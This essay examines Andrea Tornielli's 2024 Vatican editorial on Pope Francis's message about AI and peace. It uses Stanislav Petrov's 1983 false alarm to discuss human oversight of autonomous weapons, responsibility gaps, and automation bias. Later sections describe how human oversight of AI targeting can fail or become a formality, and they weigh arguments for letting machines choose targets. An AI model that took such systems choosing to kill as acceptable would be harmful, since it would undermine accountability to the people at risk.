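# Andrea Tornielli on Pope Francis's 2024 World Day of Peace message on AI

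## Pope Francis's message and Tornielli's role in Vatican media

Andrea Tornielli is an Italian journalist whom Pope Francis put in charge of the editorial side of the Vatican's media in December 2018. On 14 June 2024, the day Francis spoke to the G7 leaders about artificial intelligence, the Vatican's news site published an editorial by Tornielli called "Artificial Intelligence and the Human Factor". Tornielli uses the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm false in 1983, to explain a short passage on weapons from Francis's *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023). That text was the pope's message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. It has eight parts, and only two of its paragraphs deal with weapons and the arms trade.

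### Tornielli's post

Tornielli covered the Vatican as a journalist before he worked for it. Born near Venice in 1964, he studied the history of the Greek language and then worked for the Catholic magazine *30 Giorni* and the daily *Il Giornale*, according to the Catholic Herald. From 2011 he wrote about the Vatican for *La Stampa* and coordinated its website Vatican Insider, which appeared in Italian, English and Spanish. *Pope makes new appointments at Vatican Media* (Bordoni, 2018) reports that he had published more than 50 titles by the time of his appointment. They include *The Name of God Is Mercy*, a book-length conversation with Francis. An opinion article in the Catholic Herald (2026) describes him as a long-time supporter of Francis and treats his appointment as part of a drive for control over the Vatican's messaging. That is a critic's interpretation, but Tornielli was close to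 Francis, and readers can expect him to explain the pope's argument sympathetically more than test it as an outsider would.

Tornielli is editorial director of the Dicastery for Communication. A dicastery is a department of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. The Catholic Herald described his job as coordinating the "editorial line" of all the Vatican's outlets and developing new forms of communication.

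Tornielli still seems to be editorial director in late 2026. He kept writing editorials under Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025. The Catholic Telegraph reprinted several about Leo's first journey abroad, to Türkiye and Lebanon, with introductions that call Tornielli "our Editorial Director". A Vatican staff list also names him as director of the Editorial Department, but it still has Paolo Ruffini as prefect, or head, of the dicastery. Ruffini left on 31 October 2026 after eight years, and Montserrat Alvarado, an executive from the American Catholic broadcaster EWTN, replaced him the next day.

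When Leo named Alvarado in June, the New Daily Compass, a Catholic opinion site, called Tornielli "highly influential" and wondered how long he would stay after November. The question had some basis because observers saw the appointment partly as a way to diversify a leadership that Italians had long dominated, as McLellan wrote in *The Vatican communications revolution gets underway* (2026). But InfoVaticana, in *El Dicasterio para la Comunicación despide a Ruffini tras ocho años* (2026), reported the change of prefect without mentioning any change of editorial director.

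### The standing of a Vatican editorial

The editorial appeared on Vatican News, the Holy See's online news service. The Holy See also has a newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*, in print since 1861. According to Aleteia (2026), both belong to the Dicastery for Communication, along with Vatican Radio and the Holy See Press Office. InfoVaticana reports that the Vatican's main media reach audiences in 58 languages. At Ruffini's farewell, Alvarado called the department the pope's instrument of communication.

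A signed editorial by Tornielli therefore carries more weight than a newspaper column about the pope. Francis had chosen him for his job, which includes setting the editorial line that the other Vatican outlets follow. It is fair to read the editorial as a sign of what the Vatican's media wanted the public to take from the message in June 2024.

Tornielli's commentary is not Church teaching. In Catholic doctrine, the authority to teach belongs to the pope and the bishops, and Tornielli is a layman writing under his own name. The message, signed by Francis, is part of papal teaching, although it ranks below an encyclical, a more solemn letter in which popes set out doctrine at length. If Tornielli passes over one of the message's demands, that does not mean the Holy See has dropped it, so a diplomat who wants to know what the Holy See asks of governments has to read Francis's text.

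### The World Day of Peace and the release of the message

Pope Paul VI founded the World Day of Peace, and the Church has observed it every 1 January since 1968. The pope issues a message on a chosen theme for each one, and the message on AI was for the 57th. These messages have always been meant for people outside the Church too. Francis addresses his to "God's People", the nations, heads of state and government, leaders of other religions and of civil society, and all men and women of his time. His arguments therefore have to work for readers who don't share his faith, and some do so better than others.

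Francis dated the message 8 December 2023, and the Holy See released it on 14 December. Four speakers, Tornielli not among them, presented it to journalists in Rome at 11:30 that morning (Holy See Press Office, *Conferenza Stampa per la presentazione del Messaggio del Santo Padre Francesco*, 2023). Cardinal Michael Czerny, a Jesuit who headed the Vatican department for human development, spoke first. The other speakers were Riccardo Lufrani, a Dominican theologian; Barbara Caputo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin and co-founder of an AI company; and Mathieu Guillermin of the Catholic University of Lyon, who coordinates an international research project on neuroscience, AI and humanism.

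Cardinal Czerny's speech *The 2024 Peace Message* (2023) presents AI as a "sign of the times", a Catholic phrase for a new human reality that the Church tries to interpret in the light of the Gospel. Czerny adds that the Church may respond with gratitude or denunciation. He says AI should be judged, like anything else people make, by whether it serves the common good and protects human dignity. He calls Francis "no luddite". He also argues that because nobody can foresee where the technology will lead, everyone should follow it and speak up rather than leave the matter to owners and developers.

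### The argument of the message

Francis opens by praising human intelligence as a gift from God, who made people in his own image, and science and technology as products of its creative power. Citing the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, he writes that people who use technology to make the earth a fit home for the whole human family are carrying out God's plan. He adds that technical progress betters humanity insofar as it increases order, fellowship and freedom, but that it has also given people some options that may threaten human survival.

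People decide which of these prevails, because in Francis's view technology is never neutral. Researchers' own values and those of their culture shape what they choose to work on, so what they produce has an ethical side before anyone uses it. Czerny explained this to the journalists by comparing AI with a hammer. Whether a hammer does good or harm, he said, depends on the intentions of its user, not its manufacturer. AI systems are different because their makers build their own values into them, and the systems later reflect their users' values too. The comparison is useful but narrower than the message it introduces, because Francis makes his claim about scientific research and technological innovation in general, which would seem to include tools like hammers.

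In the message, Francis notes that AI has no single agreed definition, and he prefers the plural "forms of intelligence" for the various techniques that imitate human cognitive abilities. He wants people to regard them as "socio-technical systems", meaning that their effects depend on their technical design, the aims and interests of their owners and developers, and the situation in which they are used. The same face-recognition software can sort family photographs or pick protesters out of a crowd, and an engineer could not tell which from the code alone. Francis therefore argues that nobody can assume in advance that AI will benefit humanity, and that it is not enough to assume its designers will behave ethically. He wants institutions, new ones if necessary, to examine the ethical questions and protect the people whom AI affects.

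The plural also marks what Francis calls an "unbridgeable gap" between these systems and the human person, since they are "fragmentary" and can reproduce only certain functions of human intelligence. "Fragmentary" describes the systems' performance, and could become less accurate if machines become more capable. The gap, however, rests on the account of human dignity that opens the message, and test scores don't bear on it directly. A reader who rejects that account will want a further argument for why the gap could never close, which the message doesn't really supply.

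Francis wrote about a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the third part of the message reflects concerns about programs of this kind. They can produce fluent, coherent text that is unreliable, and they may "hallucinate", generating plausible statements that have no foundation. The problem grows when people use them in disinformation campaigns, because false news spreads and trust in the media falls. Francis also lists many other risks, including election interference, surveillance, discrimination and the exclusion of people without digital access. He includes these risks in a message about peace because he believes they can all feed conflict, but he asserts this link more than he demonstrates it and gives no example of a conflict that AI has worsened.

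The philosophical centre of the message is its fourth part, on the "sense of limit". Part of what Francis means by this concerns knowledge, and most of his argument here does not depend on religious belief. Algorithms offer statistical approximations of the future, with no guarantee. Large datasets can carry the prejudices of the place they came from. As systems become faster and more complex, it gets harder to understand why they gave a particular result. Something will always escape measurement, however great the computing power.

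The rest of the message is about how to live. Francis writes that we are mortal and that, by trying to overcome every limit through technology, we risk "losing control over ourselves". He argues that people must accept their limits as creatures to receive fulfilment as a gift. This argument is theological and will mainly persuade people who already believe they were created by God.

Francis connects the two through what he calls the technocratic paradigm, a mentality that judges everything by efficiency and technical control. He had developed the idea in his 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*, which five of the message's sixteen notes cite. He argues that when efficiency is the only criterion, it becomes unclear why a decision was made and who is responsible for it, and producers can evade their duty to the community. Czerny described the paradigm more bluntly to the journalists,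 as an unscrupulous use of technology "driven exclusively by lust for profit and vested interests". His description is narrower than Francis's, which also covers a hospital or ministry that has no profit motive but comes to value only what it can measure. Guillermin's remarks, as recorded by the Holy See Press Office, stay closer to the text. He granted that algorithms may reliably predict a diagnosis or a credit risk, but objected to relying on them uncritically, because people who attend only to what can be measured stop asking what the prediction is for.

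In the fifth part, Francis imagines AI systems that decide whether someone gets a mortgage, a job or political asylum, or whether a convicted person is likely to reoffend. He worries about scale as well as bias, because such systems remove the several levels of human mediation a case would otherwise pass through, so a systematic error can repeat across many cases and harden into social inequality. He objects on similar grounds to social credit systems, which rank citizens, and to software that steers people's choices through the options it presents. He wants producers, deployers and governments to bear clear legal responsibility for such software. His underlying objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. A risk score summarises what a person has done, with no obvious place for mercy or forgiveness, but Francis insists that people can change and leave their past behind.

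The message discusses work only briefly. Francis writes that AI is rapidly taking over jobs that only people used to do, and he sees a substantial risk that a few will gain while many grow poorer. He asks the international community to give high priority to employment and just wages. Czerny went further, telling the journalists that "knowledge machines" and robotics were already wiping out more and more jobs, "with major increases in poverty", but he gave no figures.

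The message has a separate section on education. Francis wants schools and universities to teach critical thinking above all, so that users, especially young ones, learn to question what they find online or what an AI system produces. Caputo, who teaches the subject, raised a practical obstacle that Francis doesn't mention. Students who can train and run models themselves reach a different level of understanding from those who can't, she said, but too few universities anywhere have the computers for it. The machines are so expensive that they are mostly used for private research, often even where public money paid for them. She thinks people from every part of the world need that technical training if everyone is to have a voice in how AI develops, as Francis asks.

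In the message, Francis also expresses hopes for AI, in agriculture and culture for instance, and borrows the word "algor-ethics" for the effort to build ethical values into algorithms from the first stage of research. His two most concrete demands come near the end. In the sixth part, he writes that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects and calls for human oversight of weapon systems. In the eighth, he urges nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI.

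On the day the message was released, Czerny ranked weapons as the chief concern: "We are most afraid of artificial intelligences for purposes of war." The order of the text does not single them out. When Tornielli picked out the same subject six months later, he was following an emphasis the Vatican had already given the message in public.

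## Tornielli's editorial and the Petrov story

Tornielli's editorial, *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Factor*, appeared at 15:30 on 14 June 2024, under a photograph of Francis at the G7 summit. It seems to be Tornielli's first commentary on the message. The editorial quotes the pope's passage on weapons, recounts one night in 1983, and then returns to the pope's words and to present-day war.

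L'Osservatore Romano, the Vatican's newspaper, reprinted the piece a week later, on 21 June, as *AI and the human factor* (2024). The text is almost the same, but the summary above it is bolder. In the website's summary, Petrov saved the world from a nuclear war that "could have been triggered" by a machine's error, where the newspaper has "would have been triggered". The evidence about that night fits the website's wording better.

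### The quotation from the message

Tornielli opens with four sentences from the sixth part of the message, but the first is missing its opening words. The original sentence begins "Research on emerging technologies in the area of so-called Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems", meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Francis calls that research a cause for grave ethical concern. The editorial's version begins at "Autonomous Weapon Systems", so the concern applies to the weapons themselves. No ellipsis marks the cut, and the newspaper kept the verb "is", which agreed with "research" but now has a plural subject.

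The difference matters most for early-stage work. Francis's sentence plainly covers a laboratory that has no weapon yet but is developing target-recognition software for a future drone. Tornielli's version covers it only through the surviving phrase about the "weaponization of artificial intelligence". Francis also writes, later in the same part, that ethics should come in "from the very beginning of research", so the missing words are part of a wider point. Still, the cut doesn't misrepresent him badly, because he goes on to discuss the weapons and the remaining sentences make it clear that he doesn't approve of them. Tornielli presumably wrote in Italian, and it isn't clear from the English text whether he or a translator dropped the words.

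The rest of the quotation matches the original, including the pope's reason for demanding human oversight, which is that nobody can reduce the human capacity for moral judgment to a program. Tornielli doesn't argue for this directly. He relies instead on a single episode from forty years ago, which he writes should become a "paradigm" whenever people talk about AI in war.

### The night of 26 September 1983

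Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. That night he was on duty in Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a satellite network for detecting American missile launches. Tornielli describes the tension of the time. Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and on 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Then Oko reported a missile launch from a base in Montana.

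In Tornielli's account, protocol required Petrov to notify his superiors immediately, and they would then have approved a retaliatory launch. Petrov hesitated because he expected any real attack to be massive. He judged the single missile a false alarm. When four more appeared shortly afterwards, he wondered why ground radar had not confirmed them and judged them false too. He correctly decided not to raise the alarm.

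Tornielli's outline of the incident is accurate. Thirty years later, Petrov described the same sequence in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. He said the siren sounded again a minute after the first alert, the system then reported three more launches, and the computers rated the reliability of the alert as "highest".

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the position of the satellite on watch, almost 32,000 kilometres above the earth. The satellite's infrared sensors detected rising missiles by the bright light of their hot exhaust gases. It viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the Montana base and the satellite could line up, and high clouds could then reflect sunlight straight into the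 sensors. As different clouds lit up, the system registered more launches. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, reports that a six-month Soviet investigation also attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds. Tornielli writes "refraction", the bending of light, but the correct word is "reflection".

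The lack of radar detections is weaker evidence than the editorial suggests. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 from the satellites. Even in a real attack, they would have shown nothing in the first minutes after the alarm, and Petrov decided in about five minutes, according to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). He told the BBC that other specialists, whom it calls "satellite radar operators", had registered no missiles. But PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Russian think tank, points out that his accounts of such colleagues varied. In some interviews he said that he could not use information from the monitor operators, and in others that their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide.

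Petrov rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information. If so, his superiors already knew about the alarm, and his contribution was to tell them it was false.

The most doubtful part of the story is the launch that would have followed. The BBC describes retaliation as "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. PIR Center, drawing on correspondence with Vasily Lata, a retired general, says Petrov's report would have gone to a main warning centre, which would have checked it against other systems before informing the people who could order a strike. Lata adds that Oko was still on trial and outside the control loop. But the article dismisses the Petrov legend as propaganda, and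 Forden and colleagues write that the satellites had joined the Soviet command system that year. They also say it is unclear who had authority to launch. Still, Soviet planners had organised their forces mainly to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, and the leadership would probably have waited for explosions on Soviet soil. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, he would have made a tense night more dangerous, but he probably would not have started a war.

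Tornielli also writes that people considered Oko infallible. Petrov did tell Shuster that its builders meant to rule out false alarms. But Oko was new, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists Petrov's doubts about the satellite technology among his reasons for rejecting the alert. Tornielli also gets two smaller details wrong, though neither affects the argument. He dates Petrov's death to September, but Petrov died in May 2017 and the news came out only in September. He also places the destruction of the airliner over Kamchatka, while Shuster places it over the Sea of Japan.

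### "Hiding behind algorithms"

After the story, Tornielli applies the pope's words to Petrov, a man capable "of moral judgment and ethical decision-making". He recalls Francis's view that war is madness and a defeat for humanity, and accuses some people of waging war while "hiding behind algorithms". They rely on AI to determine the targets and how to hit them, and they ease their consciences because the machine made the decision. Tornielli considers this even more serious than war itself.

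He does not name an army. Readers in June 2024 may well have thought of Gaza, since L'Osservatore Romano (2024) published an article that month calling events in the war there a "dramatic warning" about the military use of AI. The article cited reporting by the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*.

A remark Petrov made to the BBC connects his story to the accusation. He said that no one would have criticised him for passing the alarm on to his superiors. He could have hidden behind the data and his instructions, but he chose not to. Without this remark the connection isn't obvious, because Petrov caught a machine's mistake, whereas a commander who hides behind an algorithm does something wrong even if the algorithm is accurate. Tornielli doesn't use the remark, although it would have supported his point better than the one he quotes, in which Petrov says he was only doing his job.

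Just before the passage that Tornielli quotes in his editorial, Francis writes that remote-controlled weapons have lessened people's sense of "the burden of responsibility for their use". This is close to Tornielli's own complaint, but his quotation begins with the next sentence.

### How far one case can go

Oko was a warning system from 1983. It could neither choose a target nor fire anything, so it was far from an autonomous weapon, and it was not AI in the sense that worries people now. Tornielli would probably not mind this objection. In a later editorial, *AI*, Tornielli (2025) follows a Vatican document in calling AI a tool that performs tasks but does not think, which describes Oko equally well. He also warns there against attributing human characteristics to machines, which makes the earlier editorial's "electronic brain" an odd choice, even in quotation marks. The AI Incident Database,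 in *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), makes the same connection by including the false alarm in its public catalogue of incidents involving AI.

A better defence is that the human situation hasn't changed much, since someone still has a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's high-confidence report. But Petrov had an advantage that many operators of modern systems lack. He had helped to design and install the command centre, and according to the Harvard project Russia Matters, he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. An officer whose system gives results that even its makers struggle to explain would have less basis for judging them. The comparison holds, but it may make oversight look easier than it now is.

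Tornielli presents Petrov's decision as an act of moral judgment, though most of Petrov's recorded reasoning concerned facts. Petrov thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also found the alert suspiciously clear, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he wasn't sure that was possible under the circumstances. A programmer could have built at least the first consideration into the system.

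But the facts did not settle the question for Petrov, who told Shuster that he put the chance of a real attack at 50-50 and did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. He had to choose whether to risk depriving his country of several minutes' warning of a real attack or to risk confirming an attack that wasn't happening. That moral choice is the best support in the story for Tornielli's reading. In the interview that GBH published, Petrov credited instinct over reasoning and recalled his resolve not to be "the cause of World War III".

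Petrov was recalling these events three decades later, and his accounts varied. His recollections also don't establish Francis's stronger claim that nobody can program moral judgment. An engineer could program a system to treat a false confirmation as the worse mistake, but the engineer would then be making the moral choice in advance, without knowing the circumstances.

Tornielli praises a decision that "defied protocols", but it is unclear how far it did so, which makes it harder to draw a rule from the story. Forden and colleagues describe validating the satellites' warnings as the job of Petrov's centre, while PIR Center denies that analysis was any part of his duties. Either way, he had some room to doubt the warnings. He told the BBC that no rule fixed how long he could think before reporting, though he knew that every second counted. He was also the only officer in his team with a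 civilian education, and said, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." He believed that any of his colleagues, who had learned to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

If Petrov was right about his colleagues, then on any other night a human would still have been in the chain and the false alarm would have been passed up anyway. The case supports having people with the expertise, time and freedom to disagree with a machine, which an army will find much harder to provide than an officer at a console. Tornielli can fairly reply that Francis asked for oversight that is "adequate, meaningful and consistent". Petrov's was arguably adequate and meaningful, but it was not consistent, because it depended on who was on duty. The sceptics' version of events would help Tornielli here. If several layers of people stood between the alarm and a launch, the Soviet Union did not depend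 on one man's character, and a government could copy that arrangement more easily than it could find another officer like Petrov.

The Korean airliner is a counterexample in Tornielli's own text. He mentions it only to show how tense the month was, but people decided to shoot it down, and 269 people died. Petrov drew a similar lesson from his own experience, telling Shuster that someone still has to order a nuclear launch, "and a person can always make a mistake". The best reply is that human oversight requires someone who can understand the wrong to make the decision and answer for it, whether or not people are more accurate than machines. This reply works for Francis, whose passage is about moral responsibility, but less well for Tornielli, who writes that human intelligence "had seen beyond that of the machine". His claim compares the accuracy of people and machines, so a fair assessment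 of it has to include the airliner.

People remember Petrov because he was right. An officer who dismissed a real warning would be an equally vivid example for the opposite view. Petrov's case proves that a person can catch a machine's error, but it doesn't show how often people do so, or how often they overrule a machine that was correct.

The Soviet remedy was partly technical. Forden and colleagues write that from the following year, the Soviet Union apparently kept another satellite over the Atlantic to view the American missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such events. These measures guarded against this particular fault more dependably than another officer with doubts would have. But the engineers knew what to fix only after the false alarm, and that night the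 only protection was the people who read the system's output.

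## Human oversight and moral responsibility for weapons

Francis and Tornielli share an argument that takes up only three sentences of the message. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Human moral judgment is more than computation, so nobody can program it into a machine.
2. A machine therefore cannot be a morally responsible subject, meaning a being that can make moral judgments and that people can rightly praise or blame for its acts.
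3. Killing requires a morally responsible subject.
4. People must therefore oversee weapons.

Francis states all of this except the claim that killing requires a morally responsible subject, which he seems to take for granted. The philosopher Sparrow (2007) argues for that claim in *Killer Robots*. If morality applies to war at all, he writes, soldiers owe an enemy at least that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him. He holds that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who took that responsibility and why he was killed, and that an army that cannot tell them treats its enemies "like vermin". This argument does not depend on religious belief, which makes it useful for a message addressed to every government.

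The claim about computation is easier to dispute. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a similar case without appealing to faith. They argue that nobody can codify moral reasoning and that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and concludes that such weapons are not morally problematic in principle. The word "programming" is also a problem, because engineers now train many systems on examples instead of writing out rules. The fact that nobody can write down the rules of moral judgment therefore doesn't settle what a trained system could learn to do.

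Sparrow also concludes that machines cannot be held responsible, but for a different reason. He argues that holding someone responsible means treating them as deserving punishment or reward, and that only a being that can suffer can be punished. An army could dismantle a robot that had killed prisoners, but this would not punish anyone. Sparrow allows that some future machine might qualify as a moral person, though he doubts it. The argument about weapons does not require Francis's "never", only that the weapons armies can buy today cannot be held responsible for what they do.

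### Conscience at a distance

Tornielli also accuses people of easing their consciences by hiding behind algorithms. This point about psychology is different from the claim that nobody is responsible, since a commander can be fully responsible for a strike and still feel untroubled by it.

Francis makes a similar complaint about remote control, but a person already aims and fires a remotely piloted drone. If Francis is right, a weapon can be under complete human control and still dull its operator's conscience, so human control alone won't resolve Tornielli's concern.

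Francis offers no evidence for this effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) summarises psychological research that gives it some indirect support. People judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If officers judge themselves in this way, a system that attacks unless someone objects would trouble them less than one that waits for an order, which is a reason to build systems that wait for an order.

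### What adequate oversight would take

Francis does not define "adequate, meaningful and consistent" oversight. At a minimum, an officer who approves a strike needs to know what the system has found, on what evidence, and how often it is wrong in similar conditions. She also needs time to check the finding against an independent source, and the authority to refuse without damaging her career. Afterwards, investigators must be able to establish who decided what, and the people who decided must answer for it. "Consistent" means that these conditions must hold on every shift, whereas in 1983 oversight depended on Petrov being on duty.

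*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of drone swarms and other crisis technologies, treats human control as something that depends on the whole system, from design and training to deployment and review. People would control a mission's purpose, its boundaries and any morally significant classification, but not every movement of every drone. This is realistic, since nobody can steer a hundred drones at once. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, likewise asks for accountability at each stage of a decision.

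An example with invented numbers shows how easily oversight can fail. Suppose a system proposes 200 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift, and 180 of them are correct. She has 2.4 minutes for each, but a proper check, including a look at recent images for signs of civilians, takes 12 minutes, so she can check only 40. If she picks the 40 at random and checks them perfectly, she will catch about four of the 20 errors. She approves the other 160 unread, so about 16 wrong targets are approved even though a human being has signed off on every strike.

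Her commander could assign five officers to the shift or limit the system to 40 proposals. Either measure would lose much of the time or staff savings that made the system attractive. If he does neither and an investigation follows, the records will show that the officer approved the bad strikes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the system takes the blame for a failure that the wider organisation produced. The commander made the decisive choice when he set the pace, so oversight has to cover him as well.

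Now suppose the engineers improve the system until it is right 99% of the time. An officer who approves everything without reading it lets through two bad strikes instead of 16. Anyone who counts only wrongful deaths should prefer the more accurate system with this officer to the less accurate one with a diligent officer.

### The case for letting machines decide

That preference is central to a serious objection to the pope's argument. Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, exhaustion and revenge. A machine does not fear for its life, and it can wait for a clearer view before firing, even when waiting would be too dangerous to fairly ask of a recruit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents a version of this argument in which restricting autonomous weapons becomes ethically problematic if they would kill fewer innocent people.

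A well-known case reverses the roles in the Petrov story. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Francis can object to autonomous weapons even if people are no more accurate. In his speech to the G7, he said that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes. On that view, a wrongful death involves a second wrong if nobody answers for it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) made the related objection that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response in the same journal, argued that widely accepted weapons are no different in this regard. That is a fair challenge, but it may count against the accepted weapons.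 Sparrow had already written in 2007 that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies.

The Vincennes case also suggests a compromise, in which a ship can fire only when both its crew and its computer identify the target as hostile. Under this rule, the airliner would have been safe. Francis's principle that machines must not choose to kill still allows a machine to stop a person from killing. The rule would keep much of the benefit of accurate machines, though people would die when a ship was really under attack and the computer was wrong. If human involvement increases the number of innocent people killed in some kinds of fighting, the pope's position means accepting those extra deaths, and neither the message nor the editorial discusses this.

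### Who answers for the machine

Other critics accept that machines cannot be responsible but deny that this matters much, because an army can hold the commander responsible. They are answering Sparrow, who imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they could not predict everything that a learning system would do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander did not choose the target, and the machine cannot suffer punishment. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because a court could not fairly hold anyone responsible for the harm.

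Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) bases responsibility on the moment of activation, because the commander chose to switch the weapon on and nothing would have happened without that choice. Armies already think this way about artillery, where whoever orders a bombardment accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place.

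These proposals find someone to blame, but it is less clear that the blame would be fair or would give the victims what they are owed. A general who signs a blank cheque may know nothing about a particular killing, so the relatives would learn who is responsible but not why it happened. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* lists four responsibility gaps that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. In one, nobody is culpable; in two others, the moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened; and in the last, nobody is in a position to prevent it. The blank cheque addresses only culpability, at best. The argument from activation works well for a weapon that searches for tanks in an empty desert for an hour, but much less well for one that operates in a city for a week, because the commander can foresee so little of what it will do there.

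The Holy See is closer to the critics than to Sparrow, who thinks a commander's responsibility shrinks as the weapon becomes more autonomous. *Antiqua et Nova*, which Francis approved, holds that people who use AI are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". It also quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of human beings to transfer their responsibility to a machine. If responsibility always stays with people, there is strictly no responsibility gap, only people hiding from what they have done, as Tornielli charges.

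But this argument for oversight is incomplete. If the commander is responsible whatever the machine does, someone is already responsible for the killing, and it isn't obvious why anyone must also watch the weapon. The missing premise is presumably that a person who has to answer for a killing should have had the means to prevent it. That would be fair to both the commander and the people at risk from the weapon.

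### Approval as a formality

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the most awkward problem for Francis and Tornielli because it arises even where everyone agrees that a human must decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the example above, the officer would be least likely to notice the mistakes of the 99% machine.

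Sparrow expected human approval to be a temporary solution. He predicted that combat would become too fast for human decisions, that enemies would attack the communication links between weapons and their overseers, and that any country that required human approval would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

Part of this has begun to happen. In its 2026 war against Iran, the United States reportedly used a system called Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped it attack thousands of targets in a short period. Before the war, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that required more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Commanders still decide, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon, but a smaller staff presumably means fewer people in a position to notice mistakes.

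The evidence from Gaza is disputed. Early reports suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to consider each target proposed by Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important moral decision was setting that level, which happened before operators reviewed any targets.

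Some evidence suggests that training helps. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as this group. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as well tested, but that description hardly affected the comparison group. The study concludes that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

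The result is encouraging but limited. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. Cadets therefore had better reason to trust their own eyes, and some of their apparent good judgment about AI may be skill at recognising aircraft. No lives depended on the answers, and the researchers say they cannot prove that military training made the difference.

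*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that stronger human control leaves weapons with less of the autonomy that armies want. It proposes replacing the standard of meaningful human control with one of meaningful human command. That may suit a swarm, but it could also excuse the officer nearest the strike from checking anything. The pope's argument instead implies that an army should not use a weapon if it cannot give its officers the time and training to oversee it properly, because a signature does not make up for poor oversight.

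### From oversight to prohibition

Within six months of the message's release, on 14 June 2024, Francis told the G7 leaders that it was urgent to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He added, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

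Francis based this on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine can make a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A decision also involves practical wisdom, which he linked to the Greek idea of *phronesis* and considered unique to people.

The ban was to begin with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". The Italian original, in the Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024), uses "significativo", or "meaningful", instead of "proper". The English translation obscures a link to the long debate over meaningful human control.

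Requiring human control of weapons and banning autonomous ones are largely the same policy if a person has to approve each attack, because a weapon under that rule is no longer autonomous. The two policies differ if human control means only setting a mission's purpose and boundaries. A drone that picks its own human targets inside an area drawn by an officer would meet that standard but still violate what Francis told the G7.

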